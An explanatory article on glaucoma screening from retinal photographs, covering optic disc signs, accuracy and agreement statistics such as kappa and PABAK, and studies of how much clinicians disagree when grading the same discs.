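# Grader disagreement and image quality in AI screening for glaucoma from retinal photographs

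## Glaucoma, the optic disc and how screening is measured

Glaucoma is a group of eye diseases that damage the optic nerve, the bundle of fibres that carries signals from the eye to the brain. It is the world's leading cause of irreversible blindness. The review *Retinal Ganglion Cell Degeneration in Glaucoma* (2026) estimates that more than 80 million people have it. Surveys in high-income countries usually find that over half the people with glaucoma are undiagnosed, and the share can exceed 90% in low- and middle-income countries.

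Screening means testing people without symptoms to find the few who need a specialist. One cheap way to do it is to take a fundus photograph, a colour photograph of the back of the eye that shows the retina and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A grader (a specialist, an optometrist or a trained reader) then decides whether the disc looks damaged, and software can now make the same decision. Two problems affect both graders and software. Clinicians often disagree about the same disc, which leaves the right answer in doubt, and some photographs are ungradable, meaning they show too little for any decision about glaucoma.

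### What glaucoma does to the eye

In glaucoma, retinal ganglion cells die. These cells lie in the inner retina and send long fibres to the brain. Bourne and Khatib (2022), in *The optic nerve head in glaucoma*, compare the optic disc to a plughole, with more than a million fibres pouring over its edge and leaving the eye through a sieve-like sheet called the lamina cribrosa. The fibres just inside the edge form a pink or orange ring called the rim, and the hollow in the middle is called the cup. As fibres die, the rim thins, the lamina cribrosa changes shape and the cup grows.

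Raised pressure inside the eye strains the lamina cribrosa and the fibres that pass through it. It is also the only risk factor that doctors can change, as *Vascular regeneration and blood flow recovery in glaucoma* (2026) notes. Dead ganglion cells do not grow back. Medicines, laser treatment and surgery lower the pressure and can slow or stop further loss, but *Targeting the Glutaminolysis Pathway in Glaucoma-Associated Fibrosis* (2025) notes that current treatment aims to prevent damage and does not restore lost sight. This makes early detection attractive, but Michels, reviewing the evidence in 2023 for the American Academy of Family Physicians, found it insufficient to recommend glaucoma screening for the general adult population.

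Patients rarely notice early glaucoma. Visual acuity, the sharpness measured by a letter chart, falls only at the end, according to Mohamed-Noriega and Sekhar (2022), in *Defining and diagnosing glaucoma*. Before that, glaucoma removes patches of the visual field, the whole area an eye can see while it looks straight ahead. These gaps are hard to perceive. Even a healthy eye has one, because the optic disc has no light-sensitive cells, but nobody sees a dark hole there. *Asymmetrical color filling-in from the nasal to the temporal side* gives two reasons: the other eye covers the same patch, and even with one eye shut, the patch takes on the colour and texture of its surroundings. A healthy eye can also cover for a gap that glaucoma causes in the other.

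Patients' reports of visual field loss are vague. *Assessment of patient perception of glaucomatous visual field loss* summarises work by Crabb and colleagues in which patients chose words such as "missing" and "blur" more readily than "black", and some were unaware of any loss. According to *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, patients therefore do not recognise their own vision in the usual illustrations, which show black patches over a street scene, and conclude that the warning does not apply to them.

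### The signs in a fundus photograph

The best-known sign of glaucoma is a large cup. Graders express its size as the vertical cup-to-disc ratio (VCDR), the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc. Mohamed-Noriega and Sekhar treat a VCDR above 0.7 as suspicious and one above 0.8 as indicating definite glaucoma. According to *Optic neuropathies that mimic glaucoma*, the disease is unlikely below 0.4, and between 0.4 and 0.8 the diagnosis depends on other findings.

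A cut-off of 0.7 for the cup-to-disc ratio can flag more people without glaucoma than there are people with it. Bourne and Khatib report that, in most populations, 5% of people without glaucoma have a ratio of 0.7 or more. *Electrochemical Biosensors for Exosome Detection* (2026) gives a glaucoma prevalence of about 3.5% between the ages of 40 and 80. Among 1,000 people of that age, about 35 would therefore have glaucoma, and about 48 of the other 965 would have a ratio of 0.7 or more.

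The rim is more informative than the cup. In most healthy eyes it is thickest at the bottom (inferior), followed by the top (superior) and the nose side (nasal), and thinnest on the temple side (temporal). Clinicians call this order the ISNT rule. Glaucoma tends to thin the lower outer and upper outer parts of the rim first, either evenly or at one spot. Gandhi and Dubey (2013), in *Evaluation of the Optic Nerve Head in Glaucoma*, define a notch as a local defect on the cup side of the rim that spans no more than 60 degrees of its circumference, or two clock hours. The ISNT rule is only a guide, because some healthy eyes break it. *Analysis of neuroretinal rim distribution and vascular pattern* found that 37.8% of eyes with large but presumably healthy cups did so, and cites a figure of 21% for healthy eyes with ordinary cups.

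A disc haemorrhage is a small splinter- or flame-shaped bleed at or near the edge of the disc. Gandhi and Dubey give its prevalence as 0.6 to 1.4% in the normal population and 1.9 to 16.9% in people with glaucoma. It is therefore a fairly specific sign, but Mohamed-Noriega and Sekhar would not diagnose glaucoma from a single new haemorrhage. Most people with glaucoma have no haemorrhage on any given day, and the bleeds fade after about 13 weeks on average. Photographs show them more often than clinical examination does.

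The last main sign, a nerve fibre layer defect, lies outside the disc. Healthy nerve fibres give the retina faint bright stripes, which are clearest above and below the disc and show best in green light. Where a bundle of fibres has died, the defect appears as a dark wedge that runs to the edge of the disc. Local defects are very rare in normal eyes, although other diseases of the optic nerve can cause them. They often appear where the rim has a notch, or six to eight weeks after a haemorrhage at the same spot. They become rare again in advanced disease, when fibre loss is widespread.

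Disc size complicates all of this, especially the cup. Gandhi and Dubey quote a range of 0.80 to 5.54 square millimetres for disc area in one white population, and large discs have large cups because the fibres do not fill the disc. They also report, from a study in Chennai, that each extra square millimetre of disc brings about half a square millimetre of extra rim, so the other half must be cup. If a healthy disc of 2 square millimetres has a cup of 0.5 square millimetres, and both are circles, its VCDR is 0.50. At the same ratio of extra rim to extra disc, a healthy disc of 4 square millimetres has a cup of 1.5 square millimetres and a VCDR of 0.61, without any loss of fibres.

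As a result, clinicians err in both directions. They more often diagnose glaucoma in large discs with large cups, and they can mistake a small disc for normal when it already has early or even moderate glaucoma (Machado, Furlanetto and Gracitelli, 2025, *Anatomy and evaluation of the optic nerve head*). Clinicians can guard against both errors by measuring the disc before judging the cup. This is difficult in a photograph because the disc's size in the image depends on the camera's magnification and on the eye's length and focusing power.

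### What a photograph leaves out

The cup is a hollow, and an ordinary fundus photograph does not capture its depth. Bourne and Khatib warn that the cup always looks smaller without stereoscopic vision. Colour is a poor substitute for depth because the pale area at the bottom of the cup may end well short of the cup's real edge. They advise graders to follow the small blood vessels and place the edge where the vessels bend. A single photograph also cannot show growth of the cup over the years, which is far better evidence of glaucoma than the cup's size on one day.

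A retinal photograph also does not show the pressure in the eye, which clinicians measure with a tonometer. Pressure alone would be a poor screening test. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma Suspect Preferred Practice Pattern* (2020) cites a large trial in which more than 90% of people with high, untreated pressure had not developed glaucoma after five years. Treatment cut the risk from 9.5% to 4.5%. Other people lose nerve fibres at pressures in the normal range, which doctors call normal-tension glaucoma. Pressure is still useful as a measure of risk and a target for treatment.

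Measuring loss of function requires a visual field test. The patient looks at a fixed point and presses a button whenever a faint light appears elsewhere, and the machine maps the faintest light the patient sees at each point. The test depends on the patient's cooperation. Camara and Cunha (2024), in *Clinical Perspectives on the Use of Computer Vision in Glaucoma Screening*, list fatigue, inexperience and the wrong glasses among the causes of false defects. They say a defect should appear in at least two tests and match the damage at the disc before the diagnosis is considered certain.

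Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected infrared light to build a cross-section of the retina. It measures the thickness of the nerve fibre layer, which a photograph does not, and compares it with a database of healthy eyes. Machado and colleagues put its sensitivity and specificity at around 90%. However, Camara and Cunha cite error rates between 19.9% and 46.3% when the machine's software processes the scans. The databases also underrepresent many ethnic and age groups, so Mohamed-Noriega and Sekhar do not treat a red flag as proof of glaucoma or an all-green report as proof of health. OCT does not show disc haemorrhages. It also costs more than a camera and is harder to carry, so fundus photographs remain more practical for screening large populations, although doubtful cases must be sent on for the other tests.

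### Damage with and without field loss

The usual clinical definition of glaucoma requires both a characteristic pattern of damage at the optic disc and a matching defect in the visual field. Many eyes have the disc damage without the field defect, a stage clinicians call preperimetric glaucoma, after perimetry, the technical name for field testing. *The value of visual field testing in the era of advanced imaging* describes how the traditional definition excluded these eyes and newer ones include them. Once a defect is measurable, a common staging system classes the disease as early if the average loss of sensitivity is under 6 decibels and the centre of the field is largely intact.

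It is not settled whether glaucoma causes detectable structural damage before it causes detectable loss of vision. *Factors associated with visual field or structure progression occurring first* repeats the familiar figure that 25 to 35% of ganglion cells are lost before the standard field test detects anything. *Retinal Structures and Visual Cortex Activity are Impaired* (2016) likewise found thinning of the nerve fibre layer before measurable field loss. In *Does Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss Precede Visual Field Loss in Glaucoma?*, Hood (2019) re-examined the four articles behind such statements and judged that their data do not support them and may even favour the reverse. A year later, Gardiner and colleagues found that the rate of functional change in one interval predicted the rate of structural change in the next, but not the other way round, as Seminara summarises in *Do Structural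 Changes Truly Precede Functional Changes in Glaucoma?*. Both kinds of test are noisy, and which one first gives an abnormal result depends partly on the cutoff chosen for each.

How a screening study classifies its participants can have a large effect on its results. The screening study in *Genetic risk score to enhance glaucoma case detection* (2026) used three findings: field loss, a thin nerve fibre layer on OCT, and a damaged disc. It classified glaucoma as definite if a participant had field loss and at least one of the other two findings, probable if they had field loss alone or both structural findings without it, and possible if they had only one structural finding. Glaucoma is easier to detect in a study that counts only the definite group as diseased than in one that counts all three. Even within the preperimetric group, *Evaluation of Ganglion Cell–Inner Plexiform Layer Thickness*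 (2025) found that researchers use different criteria for a damaged disc. Studies also set their own thresholds for referable glaucoma, the usual target of screening software, which means signs strong enough to send the patient to a specialist.

### From photograph to referral

Most screening software for fundus photographs is a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. Fea, Ricardi and colleagues (2023), in *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma*, divide its work into two steps. In the first, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. In the second, the final part of the network turns the patterns into a score between 0 and 1, which developers usually read as the probability of glaucoma. During training, the network processes thousands of photographs with labels such as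 "glaucoma" or "healthy", and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights to move its scores closer to the labels. In use, the developer or the clinic sets a threshold score for referral, which can be changed without changing the network. An eye that scores 0.4 is referred if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

### Measures of accuracy

A study scores a grader or an algorithm against a reference standard, the answer that the study treats as correct. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging an eye raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

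The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends heavily on prevalence as well as on sensitivity and specificity. If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used to screen 10,000 people, of whom 3.5% have glaucoma, it correctly flags 315 of the 350 people with glaucoma and wrongly flags 965 of the 9,650 without it. Only 315 of the 1,280 referrals, about 25%, are correct. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have glaucoma, the same test has a positive predictive value of 90%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have the disease, is higher in the screening population (99.6%) than in the clinic (90%).

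The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it allows comparison between algorithms that use different ones, but it doesn't show how an algorithm performs at the threshold a clinic uses. An algorithm that ranks eyes very well can still refer far too many people if a new camera shifts all its scores upwards.

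### Measures of agreement

When no reference standard is beyond doubt, researchers ask instead how often graders agree with each other. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who call nearly every eye healthy will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. Chance agreement is the agreement they would reach if each gave the same number of positive and negative verdicts but assigned them to images at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two graders. Weighted kappa is used for ordered categories, and counts a disagreement between "healthy" and "suspect" as smaller than one between "healthy" and "advanced".

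The correction has an awkward side effect when one verdict is rare. Suppose two graders classify the same 1,000 eyes and agree on 900, and each flags 50 of the remaining 100 that the other does not. The table compares a balanced sample with one that resembles a screening population.

| | Balanced sample | Screening-like sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say glaucoma | 450 | 20 |
| Both say healthy | 450 | 880 |
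| They disagree | 100 | 100 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second sample, each grader flags 70 eyes in 1,000. Chance agreement is then 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, so observed agreement can exceed it by at most about 0.13. PABAK, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, replaces the calculated chance agreement with a fixed 0.5, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1.

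The graders can be equally accurate in both samples. If each is right about 94.7% of the time, on diseased and healthy eyes alike, and their mistakes are independent, their results will match the first column when half the eyes have glaucoma and the second when about 2% do. A low kappa from a screening population is therefore weak evidence of careless or unskilled grading, and comparing it with a kappa from a clinic where many patients have glaucoma makes little sense.

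The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) used data from two examiners who had checked the left eyes of 60 dogs for a defect that would rule out breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them passes and one a fail, but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the agreed verdicts to balance passes and fails, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high.

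PABAK can be high even when graders agree poorly on which patients to refer. In the screening-like sample it is 0.80, although both graders flagged only 20 of the 120 eyes that at least one of them flagged. Positive agreement measures this directly. It is twice the number of eyes both graders flagged, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of eyes on which they disagreed. It is 0.90 in the balanced sample and 0.29 in the screening-like one. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* recommends reporting kappa along with the prevalence, the positive and negative agreement, and all four cells of the table, so that readers can judge for themselves. Kowalska and colleagues point out that verbal scales, which call one kappa "fair" and another "substantial", are somewhat arbitrary.

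When graders give a number, such as the VCDR, instead of a verdict, studies often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation. In its usual form for absolute agreement, this is the share of variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between eyes. The rest comes from differences between graders and from random error. The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the eyes in the sample vary. If the true VCDRs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the graders' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80. If the same graders measure a group of more similar eyes, whose true VCDRs have a standard deviation of 0.1, it drops to 0.50, even though the graders' errors are the same size.

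## How far clinicians disagree about the same optic disc, and why

Researchers have compared clinicians' judgments of the same optic discs since the 1970s. Lichter (1976), in *Variability of expert observers in evaluating the optic disc*, found that experts differed significantly in their estimates of cup-to-disc ratios. When an expert repeated an estimate, the second was usually close to the first but occasionally far from it. Lichter concluded that the ratio was too inexact to reveal small changes in a disc and advised doctors to record their opinion of each disc as well as its appearance.

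Later studies reported kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In *Expert Agreement in Evaluating the Optic Disc for Glaucoma*, Varma, Steinmann and Scott (1992) gave 75 photographs to six glaucoma experts. The median kappa between the experts on whether a disc had glaucomatous damage was 0.50, even with stereoscopic photographs, which show depth. On flat photographs, their estimates of the vertical cup-to-disc ratio for the same disc differed by up to 0.2, so one expert might put a disc at 0.6 and another at 0.8, on opposite sides of the common cut-off of 0.7.

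*Agreement among Optometrists, Ophthalmologists, and Residents in Evaluating the Optic Disc* (Abrams, Scott and colleagues, 1994) compared six optometrists, six general ophthalmologists and six residents (ophthalmologists in training). Agreement on the vertical cup-to-disc ratio (VCDR), measured by kappa, was 0.68 among the ophthalmologists and 0.56 in each of the other two groups. All three groups flagged at least 40% of the undamaged discs. The optometrists missed more damage, with a sensitivity of 56% against 78% for the ophthalmologists and residents.

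In the European Optic Disc Assessment Trial (2010), 243 ophthalmologists from 11 countries classified stereoscopic photographs of 48 eyes with glaucoma and 40 healthy eyes. Their accuracy averaged 80.5% and ranged from 61.4% to 94.3%. Two laser imaging devices classified 93.2% and 89.8% of the same eyes correctly, which was better than most of the ophthalmologists. Hadwin, Redmond and colleagues later showed the same images to 208 optometrists (*Assessment of optic disc photographs for glaucoma by UK optometrists*, 2013). Agreement (kappa) was 0.57 among the optometrists, compared with 0.54 among the ophthalmologists.

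These eyes were probably easier to classify than those in a screening programme. A specialist in Rotterdam had already classified each one, and an eye counted as glaucomatous only if it had typical disc damage and a matching visual field defect. An eye counted as healthy only if its disc, visual field and pressure were normal and the patient had no family history of glaucoma. These criteria excluded eyes with preperimetric glaucoma and healthy eyes with suspicious-looking discs.

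### Brussels, Barcelona and Wenzhou

Three later studies used less clear-cut eyes, and each gave its graders different information. In the smallest, staff at a Brussels hospital photographed both eyes of 70 people aged 30 or over without known glaucoma on World Sight Day. They excluded one person whose photograph showed a blocked retinal vessel, leaving 138 discs from 69 people. Two graders classified each disc as normal or abnormal (glaucoma or suspected glaucoma) in less than a minute, from the photographs alone. Kappa was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.77. If each grader called about 87% of the discs normal, the overall share in the study, a kappa of 0.55 means they agreed on roughly nine discs in ten.

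The photographs led to 18 referrals, because the hospital referred anyone with an eye that either grader had flagged. Once it also referred people with an eye pressure above 21 mmHg, the total rose to 27. The two graders agreed less when they knew the pressure, and kappa dropped into the "fair" range (0.21 to 0.40). They may have disagreed about how much a raised pressure should count against a borderline disc, although in a sample this small some of the drop could be chance.

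In a second, untimed round, four graders classified the discs as normal, suspect or glaucomatous. They first judged each disc by itself, and later saw the person's other disc and the eye pressure. They agreed most when they could see both discs but not the pressure. A person's two healthy discs usually look alike, so a clear difference between them is a useful clue. The researchers recommend showing graders both eyes when building a reference standard from photographs. However, nobody in the study had a visual field test or an OCT scan, so it is unclear whether the graders were also right more often when they saw both discs.

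The Brussels researchers also noticed that doctors who had practised longer reported smaller cups. With only four graders, this could easily reflect personal habit. The researchers describe one of the two original graders as a glaucoma specialist in one place and as a junior resident in another, so the kappa of 0.55 is not good evidence of how well specialists agree.

Anton, Nolivos and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver and Intertest Agreement in Telemedicine Glaucoma Screening with Optic Disk Photos*, tested a screening programme in Barcelona on 1,006 people aged 55 to 85, drawn at random from the local population. Optometrists took a fundus photograph and OCT scans, measured eye pressure and uploaded the results. Two ophthalmologists from a pool of 16 then assessed each person independently, and two glaucoma experts settled any disagreement. Among the 896 people with good images, the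 ophthalmologists agreed in 79% of cases on whether to suspect glaucoma. Kappa was 0.37, and PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 0.5, was 0.58.

The ophthalmologists agreed more often about each test than about the final decision. Agreement was 86% for photographs (kappa 0.41, PABAK 0.72) and 89% for OCT scans (kappa 0.51, PABAK 0.78). The rule for the final decision probably explains the difference. The software marked a person as a suspect if either test looked suspicious, if the ophthalmologist ticked any sign of glaucoma, if the cup-to-disc ratios of the two eyes differed by more than 0.3, or if the pressure was above 21 mmHg. Two ophthalmologists who differed on one of the first three criteria could therefore reach opposite decisions. They could not differ on pressure, because the software applied the same limit for both.

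The study's abstract gives a kappa of 0.61 and a PABAK of 0.82 for experienced evaluators, but these figures apply only to OCT scans. For photographs, kappa was 0.39 and PABAK 0.76 between two experienced ophthalmologists, and 0.42 and 0.70 when one of the pair was less experienced, so experience made little difference to agreement. It mattered more for rim thinning, where kappa was 0.46 between two experienced ophthalmologists and 0.18 in mixed pairs. Across all pairs, kappa was 0.61 for disc haemorrhages but only 0.12 for nerve fibre layer defects.

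The lowest agreement comes from a study in Wenzhou, China, *Evaluating Diagnostic Concordance in Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma Among Academic Glaucoma Subspecialists* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Three specialists from different institutions, each with at least 20 years' experience of glaucoma, used shared written criteria to classify 464 eyes as glaucomatous, suspect or free of glaucoma. They had photographs, OCT scans, visual field tests and medical histories to work from. Fleiss' kappa for agreement among the three was 0.149. All three gave the same answer for 30% of the eyes, two agreed for 59%, and all three differed for 11%.

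The choice of eyes made agreement harder. Two residents had screened the participants beforehand and passed on only suspicious cases, so the study contained few obviously healthy eyes, and most of the eyes had at most mild field loss. Graders are also more likely to disagree when choosing among three categories than between two. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Hood and colleagues, in which three experts who also had photographs, OCT scans and visual fields agreed on 60% of 50 eyes, with a kappa of 0.50.

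The kappas of 0.55, 0.37 and 0.149 cannot be used to rank the doctors of Brussels, Barcelona and Wenzhou by skill, because the tasks and the patients were too different. But the Wenzhou specialists disagreed on most of the eyes, even though they had written criteria and more information and experience than most people who read screening photographs.

### One grader on two occasions

Graders do not always give the same answer when they see the same photograph twice, so some disagreement would remain even if one person graded every photograph. Researchers measure this by showing graders some photographs again without telling them which ones. In three of the studies, graders agreed with their own earlier answers more than they agreed with each other.

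| Study | Graders | Kappa between graders | Kappa for the same grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert Agreement in Evaluating the Optic Disc for Glaucoma* | 6 glaucoma experts | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| European Optic Disc Assessment Trial | 243 ophthalmologists | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Hadwin and colleagues | 208 optometrists | 0.57 | 0.71 |

These figures can be used to roughly separate random error from lasting differences between graders. If random error were the only problem, two graders would agree with each other about as well as each agrees with their own earlier answers. Among the UK optometrists, kappa fell 0.29 short of perfect agreement when the same grader assessed a photograph twice, and 0.43 short when two graders assessed it. The first shortfall is about two-thirds of the second, which suggests that random error accounts for about two-thirds of the disagreement between optometrists. Among the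 six experts in 1992, it accounts for about half. These estimates are approximate, and graders who recognise a repeated photograph will look more consistent than they are.

In the European trial, ophthalmologists varied widely in how well they agreed with their own repeat gradings, with kappa ranging from -0.13, which is worse than chance, to a perfect 1. The extremes are partly due to small numbers, since Hadwin and colleagues' set, which used the same photographs, had only 16 duplicates. *The Effect of Education on the Assessment of Optic Nerve Head Photographs* (Andersson, Heijl and colleagues, 2011) used only six duplicates for each of 96 doctors at a meeting in Malmö, whose average kappa was 0.53.

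### Different thresholds

Two graders may consistently disagree about which discs look worse, or they may agree on that but set different thresholds for referral. Suppose they rank 1,000 discs identically, but one refers the worst 100 and the other the worst 200. They disagree on 100 discs, and kappa is only 0.62. The same grader refers the disc in all 100 cases, which indicates that their thresholds differ. If they were equally strict and the 100 disagreements came from random error, each would refer about 50 discs that the other passed.

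The European ophthalmologists and the UK optometrists judged the same photographs but appear to have had different thresholds for identifying glaucoma. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Nonmydriatic Fundus Photography for the Detection of Glaucoma* reports a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 87.4% for the ophthalmologists. The optometrists' medians were 92% and 74%, so they caught more glaucoma but raised more false alarms. Overall accuracy was about 80% in both groups.

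Signal detection theory, a model from psychology, separates skill from threshold. It assumes that each disc arouses some degree of suspicion in the grader, and that the values for healthy and glaucomatous discs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Skill is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the threshold is the level of suspicion at which the grader says "glaucoma". Both follow from sensitivity and specificity:

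threshold = z(specificity)

skill = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the threshold is the distance above the centre of the healthy curve. Skill was about 1.8 for the ophthalmologists and about 2.0 for the optometrists. That gap means little, because one group's figures are averages and the other's are medians. Their thresholds differed more, at about 1.15 for the ophthalmologists and 0.64 for the optometrists.

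Hadwin and colleagues also interpret the result as a difference in threshold. They suggest that an optometrist may worry more about missing glaucoma than about sending a healthy person to hospital, whereas an ophthalmologist who gives a false alarm may start unnecessary treatment. The test may also have made the optometrists more cautious than usual, since they knew they were being assessed and probably guessed that the set contained far more glaucoma than the 2% or so they saw at work.

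Thresholds also vary within a profession. Denniss, Echendu and colleagues (2011), in *Discus*, asked 12 experts to rate 100 discs on a five-point scale from "definitely healthy" to "definitely damaged". Twenty of the discs came from eyes with repeatable visual field loss, which served as the reference standard. The experts separated these from the rest about equally well, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.85, but used the scale very differently despite receiving the same instructions.

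The 12 experts' combined ratings had an AUC of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.78 for a single expert. A difference in strictness would not lower the AUC, so the improvement suggests that the experts also made individual errors in ranking the discs, and that these partly cancelled out in the combined rating. Even the combined rating detected only about 60% of the eyes with field loss at a specificity of 90%.

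In Wenzhou, the proportion of eyes that each specialist diagnosed with glaucoma ranged from 28.7% to 69.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lowest figure to that specialist's stringent threshold. Even if the specialists with the lowest and highest figures had ranked the eyes identically, they would have disagreed about the diagnosis in at least 40.5% of them. A consistent difference in thresholds should be easier to correct than random error, because graders can agree on a common threshold, whereas random error calls for repeated or independent readings. But neither shared instructions for the *Discus* experts nor shared criteria in Wenzhou produced a common threshold.

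### What makes a disc hard to judge

Graders define the cup in different ways. Some of Lichter's experts used colour and contour together to find its edge, while others judged the hollow and the pale area separately, and the two methods gave different measurements. Experts who judged them separately did not differ significantly from one another in their estimates of the hollow, and their figures for the pale area closely matched the cup-to-disc ratios from the combined method. This suggests that the combined method relied mostly on colour, which is a poor guide to the cup's edge. Experts who judged the two separately also tended to call more discs diseased, so the choice of method could affect the diagnosis.

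Graders agree less about the rim than about the size of the cup. *Intraobserver and Interobserver Agreement in Measurement of Optic Disc Characteristics* (1988) reports a kappa between observers of 0.74 for the VCDR and 0.58 for the rim. The low agreement on rim thinning in Barcelona fits this.

Graders can allow for the misleading effect of disc size only if they judge the size correctly, and they often disagree about it. In *Stereoscopic vs. monoscopic photographs on optic disc evaluation and glaucoma diagnosis* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2022), 21 general ophthalmologists classified disc size as normal or abnormal on flat photographs. Kappa was 0.28 between the ophthalmologists and 0.18 between their answers and those of a panel of glaucoma specialists.

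Severe short-sightedness, or high myopia, stretches the eye and can tilt the disc or distort the tissue around it. Doctors disagree about whether some of these changes are signs of glaucoma. In Wenzhou, the strictest specialist attributed these changes to myopia and the other two did not. Agreement was lower in highly myopic eyes. Yang and colleagues excluded such discs, along with fully tilted ones and poor photographs, so their figures probably overstate agreement on unselected photographs.

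### Flat and stereoscopic photographs

Seeing depth should make the edge of the cup easier to find. In studies from 1976 and 1992, experts judged cups to be larger in stereo than in flat photographs. In the 1992 study, the largest difference between experts was slightly smaller in stereo (0.16) than in flat photographs (0.2).

Yang and colleagues compared flat and stereoscopic photographs of 519 eyes. Ophthalmologists rated the likelihood of glaucoma on a four-step scale from "none" to "definite", and saw the two versions of each disc at least a month apart. Kappa between ophthalmologists was 0.36 with flat photographs and 0.40 with stereoscopic ones. When the same ophthalmologist rated a disc in both formats, kappa was 0.64, so ratings differed more between ophthalmologists than between formats.

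Stereo photographs helped most with uncertain cases. For eyes that the specialist panel had called probable glaucoma, kappa between the ophthalmologists and the panel was 0.24 with stereo and 0.12 without. The average VCDR was nearly the same, 0.690 in stereo and 0.684 in flat photographs. The flat photographs also covered a wider area of the retina, which made the disc a smaller part of the picture, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of stereo.

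UK optometrists seem to judge flat disc images much less accurately than stereoscopic ones, but the evidence comes from different patients. *Impact of optical coherence tomography on diagnostic decision‐making by UK community optometrists* found that they classified about 65% of flat disc images correctly and missed 46% of the glaucoma cases. In Hadwin and colleagues' study, optometrists scored 80% with stereoscopic photographs. Unlike the stereoscopic study, the flat-image study counted suspected glaucoma as disease and included damaged discs without field loss. These harder cases probably explain some of the gap.

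### Experience, extra information and time

Experience helps, but years in practice are a poor measure of it. Among the UK optometrists, Hadwin and colleagues found almost no link between accuracy and years since qualification. Optometrists with further qualifications were more accurate, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, and kappa was 0.63 among them, compared with 0.55 among the rest. Those who had worked in hospitals, where they could compare discs with visual field results, were also more accurate. The optometrists' ratings of their own confidence, given before the test on a scale from 1 to 7, did not predict their scores. Selecting graders by examination is stricter than selecting them by profession. In AIROGS, a large project on glaucoma screening software, only 30 of 90 candidate graders passed the test.

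A one-hour lecture on how to examine a disc did little to help the 96 doctors Andersson and colleagues tested in Malmö. Sensitivity rose from 70% before the lecture to 80% after it, but specificity stayed at 68%. The share of "uncertain" answers fell from 22% to 13%, but the doctors became less consistent, with the average kappa for each doctor's agreement with themselves falling from 0.53 to 0.43. The researchers point out that the practice session at the end of the lecture contained only four healthy discs, which may explain why the doctors did not get better at recognising them.

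Novices and experts also reason differently. Ghaffar, Furtado and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Decision-Making Variability Between Novice and Expert Optometrists for Glaucoma*, asked 14 optometrists to think aloud while reviewing four patients' records. The experts had at least four years of practice and saw more glaucoma patients than their colleagues. They weighed the patient's overall risk and looked for change between visits. The novices worked through the findings step by step and relied more on outside references.

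With limited records, the experts reached the same decision as the patient's original clinic in 7 of 35 evaluations (20%), and the novices in 7 of 69 (10%). With the full history of earlier visits, the experts did so in 5 of 12 (42%) and the novices in 8 of 21 (38%). A history probably helps because it shows change. However, only one patient's records included the full history, so the improvement may be specific to that patient. The researchers had also chosen cases likely to divide opinion, and the original clinic may have been wrong, so these percentages are a poor measure of ordinary accuracy.

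Other kinds of information have mixed effects. Seeing the other eye increased agreement in Brussels, and knowing the eye pressure reduced it. Graders seem to agree more on OCT than on photographs. The Barcelona results suggest this, as does a study by Blumberg and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which kappa between graders was 0.40 for OCT, 0.16 for photographs and 0.13 for visual fields. OCT reports mark thin areas in colour, which leaves less to the grader's judgement. But when an extra test conflicts with another, graders may disagree about which to believe.

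The effect of time pressure is harder to establish. The Brussels researchers suspected that haste contributed to disagreement in their first round, but the second round also had different graders and an extra category, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of time. Haste is clearly not the whole explanation, because the doctors in Malmö had no time limit and still classified only about 69% of the discs correctly before the lecture, not counting those they marked as uncertain.

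### Measuring by protocol

Graders can agree almost completely when they measure a disc instead of diagnosing it. At a reading centre in Philadelphia, glaucoma specialists trained three graders who were not doctors for two hours a week over five months. Two of the three then outlined the cup and disc in each of 2,554 stereoscopic photographs. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from real differences between eyes, was 0.99 for disc area. For cup area, it was 0.90 when the graders used colour to find the cup's edge and 0.92 when they used surface shape and the bends in the vessels.

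Graders agreed less on the ratio of cup to disc, which matters more for glaucoma. The intraclass correlation for the ratio of the outlined areas was 0.74 with the colour method and 0.61 with the contour method. Large discs usually have large cups, so much of the agreement on cup area probably reflected disc size, and the ratio removes most of that effect. In people without glaucoma, whose ratios presumably varied less, the correlation with the contour method was only 0.35. Two graders' ratios differed by more than 0.1 in 29% of photographs with the colour method and 35% with the contour method.

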